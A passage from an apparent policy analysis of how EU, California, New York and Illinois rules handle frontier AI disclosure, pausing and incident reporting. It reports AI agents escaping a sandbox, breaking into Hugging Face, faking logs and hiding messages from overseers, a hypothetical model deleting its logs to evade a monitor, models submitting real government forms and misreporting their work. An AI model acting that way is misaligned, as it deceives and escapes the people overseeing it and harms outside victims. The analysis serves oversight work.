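California requires Alder's transparency report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the log test was part of such an assessment, the summary should cover it. Alder might argue that the test concerned ordinary reliability, since deleting a log is far less serious than a catastrophe such as killing more than 50 people. That argument would be weak if Alder's framework treated hidden actions as a sign that a model could evade control.

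Alder could not write that it had found no evidence of the model evading oversight. It knows about the 14 cases, so the good-faith exemption wouldn't protect it. Claiming that its monitor "reliably" detects concealment would also be risky, because the monitor missed one case in seven.

Alder could redact the prompts that led to the deletions, since attackers might use them. It would have more trouble justifying a redaction of the number 14, which wouldn't help a competitor build the model or an attacker defeat the monitor. But Alder has to publish only a summary, so it can leave the number out without redacting anything or explaining why. For a company that wants to say little, this is much easier than justifying a redaction.

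The state receives no separate report before the release. The deletions happened in a test designed to provoke them, so they are not a critical safety incident. If Alder sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, the Office of Emergency Services may first learn of the model's use inside the company on 30 June, 11 weeks after that use began and nine days after the public got access.

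New York would receive much the same documents. In Illinois, an auditor could later ask how Alder had applied its framework to the 14 cases.

If Birch, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, made the same discovery, its basic American transparency reports would not have to mention it, though Birch could not lie about it. If Birch had signed the Code, it would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report with the test results. Companies that qualify as small or medium-sized can give less detail.

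### Models that only the developer uses

A developer's engineers usually start using a model before customers do. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and use them to automate parts of AI research. That gives a deceptive model a chance to interfere with the company's own tests and monitoring.

Public documents can also lag behind the models a company is using, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Someone who reads every system card may still be learning about older models.

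The *internal deployment gap* is the time between when these risks begin and when the main disclosure duties apply. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company could run a model on its own systems for a year, and let outside evaluators test it, without having to publish a transparency report.

SB 53's internal-use summaries cover part of this gap. They apply to frontier models whether or not the company ever releases them, and they go to the state on a schedule that doesn't depend on a launch. They therefore reach unreleased models more directly than the Model Report does.

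However, the developer only has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it decides when to make an assessment and what to examine. Its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so it can't easily do nothing. But the framework provision on reviewing risks before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house doesn't define "extensively", so one company might apply it when 50 engineers have access and another when most of the staff do.

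SB 53 also doesn't say what a summary must contain. A developer could report that the risk is low without mentioning what tools its agents have, how often they break rules or how many of their actions it monitors. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment. Three months is a long time between summaries if the risk from internal agents can grow substantially within months, as METR warned in May 2026.

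California's office must limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office may share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies. If a summary described an agent probing federal computers, New York could clearly warn the federal government, but California would have to find authority outside that provision.

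The Code's framework applies to models that a Signatory is developing or using, and its risk assessment runs throughout a model's life. But a Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a model that never reaches the market doesn't need one. When a report is due, the AI Office may then learn how the company used the model over the previous six months, after any damage from that use has happened.

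Two provisions give the AI Office earlier information about models in development. A Model Report for a released model must outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Problems with an unreleased model can also require the company to update its report on a similar model already on the market. But the company could say the two are not similar if the unreleased model is much more capable than anything on the market, which makes this duty weakest for the models the AI Office would most want to know about.

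### OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that works on tasks for extended periods, after the model acted against instructions. Probably none of these laws required OpenAI to tell the public.

California's SB 53 does not require a transparency report when a developer uses a model internally. OpenAI did have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the model's behaviour may have belonged in one. But the summary would have been confidential and might have arrived weeks later, and SB 53 doesn't specifically require a developer to mention that it paused a model. Disobeying an instruction is not by itself a critical safety incident, and even if the model's conduct had met that definition, the report would have gone to officials, not the public.

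OpenAI has also signed the Code. If a similar model was on the European market, the episode might have required an updated Model Report. The AI Office would have received the report, but OpenAI would have had to publish a summary only if one was necessary to assess or reduce the risk. New York's and Illinois's disclosure duties had not yet started.

A company's own framework could create a duty to tell the public. If a large developer's SB 53 framework promised to announce such pauses, California could enforce that promise. A competitor that had made no such promise and paused a model for the same reason could lawfully have said nothing. The ban on false statements would have applied only to what it chose to say about the risk.

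Voluntary disclosure puts companies that report bad news at a disadvantage. OpenAI's disclosure gave critics a specific failure to discuss, while a company that kept quiet might look safer. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI's models disobey more often than other companies' models or OpenAI is just more willing to report it. Requiring every large developer to disclose such failures would make the comparison fairer.

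### What secrecy protects and what it costs

California's legislature justified keeping internal-use summaries secret by saying that publishing them might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." This is a good reason to withhold some details. An exact account of what a monitor misses would help a thief who had broken into the company, and it might also help a model, since text published online can end up in training data. Companies may also write more frankly when competitors can't read the summaries.

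The case for keeping the whole document secret is weaker. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use risk assessments subject to its public disclosure requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that provision among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The safety reason for secrecy may have been sincere, but the legislature could have required redacted public summaries, as it did for released models.

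Withholding information from the public is also easier to defend when the regulator receives more of it. In Europe, the public sees little of a Model Report, but the AI Office sees nearly everything and can ask for more samples. In California, the public cannot see the internal-use assessments, and the state receives only summaries of them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", and notes that developers report internal-use risks only privately. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly argues that SB 53 makes developers disclose their intentions without verifying that they comply. This is slightly unfair, because large developers must also summarise the results of their assessments. But it is right about verification,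 because SB 53 gives readers who doubt a summary no way to see the evidence behind it.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it is an early step, and Ziosi and her co-authors describe its aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The internal-use summaries currently serve that aim poorly, because few officials may read them and California's annual public report, which begins in 2027, must cover critical safety incidents but need not mention internal use.

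More access would not solve everything. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If specialists working inside OpenAI had this much difficulty, a member of the public with a longer summary could not verify much either. Outsiders could still compare companies and notice when a company changed its account.

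Developers could publish some facts that would be useful to the public but of little use to an attacker, such as how many times they had paused internal use of a model, what general kind of behaviour led to each pause, and what share of agent activity they monitored. These facts would reveal far less about how a company works than the training details that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, though a company might still object to publishing them.

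New York may be able to publish such figures without a new law. From January 2028 its office must produce an annual report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except where publication would compromise trade secrets or security. The office could combine the internal-use summaries it receives and report how often large developers had paused a model, without naming them, but only if the summaries include pauses. New York's law, like California's, does not expressly require that.

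## Deciding whether to release, pause or withdraw a model

A developer that discovers its model hides its actions has to decide whether to sell it anyway. In the EU, the Commission can demand that a company take a model off the market. The American state laws require large developers to disclose what they know about catastrophic risks, but let them decide whether to sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models in 2026, apparently without any law requiring it.

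### The Code's rule on unacceptable risk

Commitment 4 of the European Commission's Code requires each Signatory to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For the four risks that every Signatory must assess, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's public framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four, so either the fuller version available to the AI Office contains some or OpenAI has not met this requirement.

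The company then compares the model with its criteria and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability and safeguards that might stop working. If the company learned that an earlier model had sandbagged, for example, it should leave a larger margin for the next one.

Measure 4.2 lets a Signatory proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment before going ahead. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so it could require a company to stop training a model or stop its own engineers from using it.

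The main weakness is that the company writes the criteria and judges whether its model meets them. The AI Office can question the result, because the Model Report must explain how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. A developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to recall it, since people will keep their copies. The Code lists delaying publication of the weights as a possible safeguard.

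### What regulators can stop

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The power also applies to companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta. But it concerns models on the market, so it would be a poor tool for stopping a company from using a dangerous model internally.

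California's SB 53 sets no level of danger above which releasing a model is illegal. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the review found serious risks or inadequate safeguards, the company could publish an honest summary of those findings and still release the model, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework.

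New York came closer to a release standard. An earlier version of its RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the legislature removed the ban. The ban would have been hard to apply to deception. For example, a court might have struggled to decide whether it was unreasonable to release GPT-6 Astra after Apollo Research's inconclusive tests. The Illinois law also relies on frameworks, reports and audits.

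Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose model deleted its logs, learns after release that the model gets past its monitor much more often than the tests suggested. Under the Code, Alder would have to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk were no longer acceptable. If Alder did nothing, the Commission could intervene. The three state laws would let Alder keep selling the model as long as it met its reporting duties, told the truth and had not promised to stop selling it.

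### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A large developer's SB 53 framework could make up for the lack of a release standard if it included a promise to stop. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers might set the pace of development.

Others accept much of this reasoning. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries.

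But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A company that makes a pledge before it has a valuable model waiting for release also lets its staff know in advance what it will do.

The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's broader strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. A pledge to pause seems like an ideal practice for them to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the strategy itself in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and noting that competing to set it also encourages other companies to race towards more powerful AI.

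### What OpenAI's "Critical" level requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains a rule about halting development. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

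At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is a fairly weak condition, because a company can do it before building them or showing that they work.

The Critical level does not prohibit release. As with other promises in the Preparedness Framework, it's also unclear whether California could enforce the halt.

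### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It was sensible to act without proof, since a developer that waits for it may train or use a dangerous model for weeks without the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that month.

OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI could still release the model because it considered the safeguards good enough.

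In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns.

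This decision is more relevant to deception than the earlier ones about Astra's hacking ability. A model that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly can leave its user with false beliefs, whatever the cause. OpenAI was willing to delay its flagship product over this kind of behaviour, even though its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception.

The delay was fairly short. By 27 October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. Help Net Security reports that Terra has the protections built for Astra, and that OpenAI found it more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and admit its limitations. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

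| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | No such announcement |
| August | Paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks | No pause |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | No designation; OpenAI set the level itself |
| 3 September | Began a restricted release of Astra | A transparency report in California, but no restriction |
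| Late September | Paused training of its most capable systems and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently neither step |
| By 27 October | Released GPT-6.1 Terra at the Critical level | A transparency report, but no particular safeguards |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | A transparency report, but no particular safeguards |

The Code is the most likely source of a duty to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI has signed it. Measure 4.2 would have barred OpenAI from proceeding if it had found the model's risks unacceptable under its own criteria. But OpenAI said only that the model fell short of what it wanted, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model posed an unacceptable systemic risk. Grande (2026), a legal reporter, describes both companies' recent pauses as voluntary.

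Pistillo and colleagues report that safety committees and senior staff, such as chief executives and chief scientists, still decide whether to release, pause or withdraw a model. But they warn that companies may soon let AI agents approve expensive training runs or the release of other models. A deceptive agent with that authority could approve a successor that tests had shown to be misaligned.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who made each decision, who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse it. They also argue that a power to stop a model is unproven until someone has used or tested it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that it can stop a model, at least when the delay lasts weeks.

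### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before starting, and moved engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety. No safety incident prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

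Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It began requiring staff to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes this waiting period as experimental.

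Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay wasn't entirely new, because Anthropic had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its share offering.

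As Tech Trenches accepts, the prospectus makes the delay more believable because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle most of the remaining doubt by confirming the dates, but that would not show whether the waiting period is long enough. Fourteen days is about ten working days, half of what the Code recommends for outside evaluation of a new model.

The delay also weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It might reply that a short, voluntary delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended pause required by its policy.

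### Proposals for a binding halt

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only in extreme cases, and only with a judge's approval. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, which would allow the government to intervene earlier. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out its terms.

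| | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (limits from Anthropic's June 2026 proposal) | Companies that offer outside users a system developed with over $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Grounds for action | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Loss of control, such as hiding actions from monitors or sabotaging a shutdown; or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
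| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials |
| Possible orders | A halt to the model's release or use | Anything from limiting access to a complete shutdown, in proportion to the danger |

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need to show more than deception to justify an order. It would have to show, for example, that a model's escape could soon cause enormous harm. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. An order would still be possible because the test concerns future risk, but a judge would be harder to persuade without an example of such harm.

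Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order a developer to limit a widely used model that hid its capabilities from the developer's monitoring system, even if no one had been hurt. The developer would carry out the order, and officials could inspect its records to confirm that it had.

However, the act's definitions seem to exclude models used only by the developer's own staff, because these have no outside users and earn no direct revenue. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. The sponsors could include internal models by basing coverage on the company's total revenue.

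Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a law like the Kill Switch Act quickly enough against a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that kill switch proposals leave unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when.

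Thierer's point about speed is a good reason not to rely on federal orders alone. But the act would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow or shut down their models, which would help even if the company acted first. It resolves some of Klaassen and Frazier's questions by naming the official in charge and listing triggers. Terms such as "a goal its developer never intended" would still need defining, because a model that misread an ordinary request could arguably fit them.

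Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which covers only very large commercial systems.

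In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than Anthropic's draft bill would provide, at least as Baker Botts describes it. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds but lack matching safeguards. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That would give evaluators at least about 42 working days to look for deception before the model could influence its successor.

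### The argument over slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build more capable AI, and its abilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet.

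That forecast is Amodei's own judgement, and the breach did little economic damage. He makes a stronger argument about how companies could use the extra time. He writes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers had little to study. Now that they have plenty of examples, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

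Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued instead for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

The Trump administration has opposed a slowdown. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself, for instance by making it harder for new competitors to enter.

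Anthropic's draft bill only partly supports this criticism. Its duties would apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic, so most start-ups would not face them. But the draft would override some state laws and bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, which would protect the largest developers from other regulators. Congress could remove those protections and keep the safety duties.

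Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back its own unsafe models, a common limit may be unnecessary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions that autumn give this view some support.

It depends, however, on each company noticing the problem and being willing to bear the cost. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra was exceeding its instructions, but it might have released a model that was better at hiding such behaviour. The cost of waiting is also rising. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, and investors will expect the company to use it.

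A coordinated slowdown would ease the competitive pressure, but companies would need a way to check that their competitors were complying. An American law could require inspections at American companies but not in China, so Amodei treats international coordination as a separate, harder step.

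## Reporting an incident

OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, concluded that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. California's definition of a reportable incident excludes most events that injure nobody, no matter how badly the developer lost control of its model.

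### Definitions and deadlines

The Code sets a different deadline for each type of serious incident. California, New York and Illinois use a single category, the "critical safety incident", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) points out that their laws define it identically. Kodama and Chen summarise the deadlines in the Code, California and New York.

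| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| The Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| The Code | Follow-up on any of these | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
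| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, apparently from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

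The Code also requires much more detail than California does. A Signatory has to explain the root cause, the chain of events, and what it has done or recommends doing in response. It must also tell the companies and people who use its model how to report incidents. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. One paragraph would probably be enough. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

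The definitions of a reportable incident differ even more than the deadlines. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was harmed, a Signatory would have five days to tell the AI Office, but SB 53 would not require a report.

### Which incidents require death or injury

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, which concerns deceptive models, is the only one that can apply before any harm has occurred.

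Suppose an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of a bank's property without injuring anyone. This incident would fit none of the three categories that depend on harm, so the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth clause describes.

SB 53's 24-hour rule has a similar gap, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. An escaped agent might be interfering with a hospital's equipment and likely to kill someone within hours. Read literally, the rule would not require the developer to warn anyone until the agent had injured a patient, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The legislature probably didn't intend this result. Other laws might require a warning, and any sensible company would give one.

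An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators responded to opponents by narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it didn't already know.

### The clause on deceptive models

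The fourth clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". A false statement in a log would surely count. It is less clear whether it counts if an agent just avoids writing something down.

The deception must be "against the frontier developer", so an agent that lied to a customer about its work would not meet this condition, even if the customer lost a lot of money. A lie to an outside evaluator is harder to classify because the evaluator may be working on the developer's behalf.

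The model must use deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer". A coding agent that falsely claims to have run tests has deceived its developer, but it has not necessarily subverted a control. If it makes the same claim to get past a required safety check, it probably has subverted one. An agent can also get past a control without deceiving anyone, for example by using a software flaw to leave a restricted environment.

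Deception is reportable only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers regularly run tests designed to elicit deception, and without this exclusion every test that succeeded might be reportable. "This behavior" seems to refer to the deception, so the exclusion would not cover deception that occurs during a test designed to measure something else. Kodama and Chen also read it this way.

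Lastly, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause gives no baseline for the increase. It could be the risk from earlier models, or the risk the developer believed existed before the incident. The second reading would cover more incidents, because an incident can reveal an existing danger.

An event must satisfy every part of the clause, so a developer that is sure its model deceived it can still decline to report if it believes catastrophic risk has not materially increased.

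### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to OpenAI, the only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

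The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They gave themselves greater privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

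Hugging Face found that the attackers had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

METR's investigation, published in late August, showed how extensively the agents had coordinated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board and about 700 joined the attack. They left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

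### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

**Deceptive techniques.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They were more confident after METR's report. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their later view that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" and studied OpenAI's automated scoring system out of concern that it might detect their cheating. Faked logs are also good evidence of deception. The scoring system and the logs belonged to OpenAI, so the deception seems to have been aimed at the developer.

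**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents subverted a control when they escaped the sandbox, but they did it mainly by exploiting a flaw. The faked logs fit the clause better, because OpenAI would rely on logs to find out what its agents had done. The case would be strongest if the false entries had delayed OpenAI's discovery of the breach, though the clause doesn't seem to require that the deception succeed.

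**Outside a test for deception.** KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion is closer to the text. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to see whether agents would fake their logs or attack an outside company.

Arnold and Llerena consider **increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or a $1 billion loss. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential for harm, so greater hacking skill may not be enough by itself.

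There is a reasonable argument, however, that the incident revealed a materially greater risk if the comparison is with what OpenAI believed in June. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had just done both. The breach also showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate without OpenAI stopping them.

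The breach plausibly met the first three elements, but whether it met the fourth is debatable. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings about concealment, so his statement doesn't settle how the clause applies to faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

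The deadline is unclear too. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 5 August if the 15 days ran from then. But if the breach became a critical safety incident only because of the faked logs, the 15 days might have started when OpenAI discovered them. On that reading, a company that is slow to examine its logs gets more time to report.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer must often investigate to find out whether its model deceived it or became more dangerous. The legal duty to report therefore depends on information that a report is supposed to help produce. A simpler rule would require a short notice whenever a model breaks out of its developer's restrictions and reaches an outside system, and leave the question of deception for later.

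SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have used that route. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

The decision also affects what the legislature learns. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on critical safety incidents. If officials still consider the breach below the threshold, the report doesn't have to mention it.

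In Europe, the breach would most obviously count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 21 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 26 July. The Code's categories depend on harm and don't mention deception, so it would not have mattered whether the agents had faked their logs. This is a weakness when a model deceives its developer but does no damage, a case the Code's incident rules probably would not cover, though California's clause could.

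### What investigators could examine

OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had responded.

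The investigation therefore revealed much more about the agents than about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question. A report under SB 53 might not have answered this either, because California's form has no question about when the company first saw warning signs.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. But Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the legal mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could demand documents and testimony, and bring in specialists such as METR. To limit the burden on developers, it would investigate only when an incident met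 a clearly defined trigger, and would stay within the facts of that incident.

An agency like this would remove the need for the developer's permission, which is the main weakness of the current arrangement. It would not solve the technical problems. For example, METR and Redwood could not query the unreleased model, and a legal order would not recover relevant data that a developer had already deleted.

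### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one of the incidents ended up on 15 systems, including one at a security company.

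These breaches fit SB 53's clause less clearly than OpenAI's do. The models had received false information about their environment, and there is little sign that they deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. This difference might not matter to the victims, because an attack does the same damage whether a deceptive model or a badly configured test caused it.

In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving United States visa forms. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

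Another of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and told the police in early October. Neither event would likely count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was injured and the models do not appear to have used deception to subvert Anthropic's monitoring. Even a 72-hour reporting rule would not have shortened the ten weeks before Anthropic noticed the tip, because the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident.

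### The Australian Medicare portal

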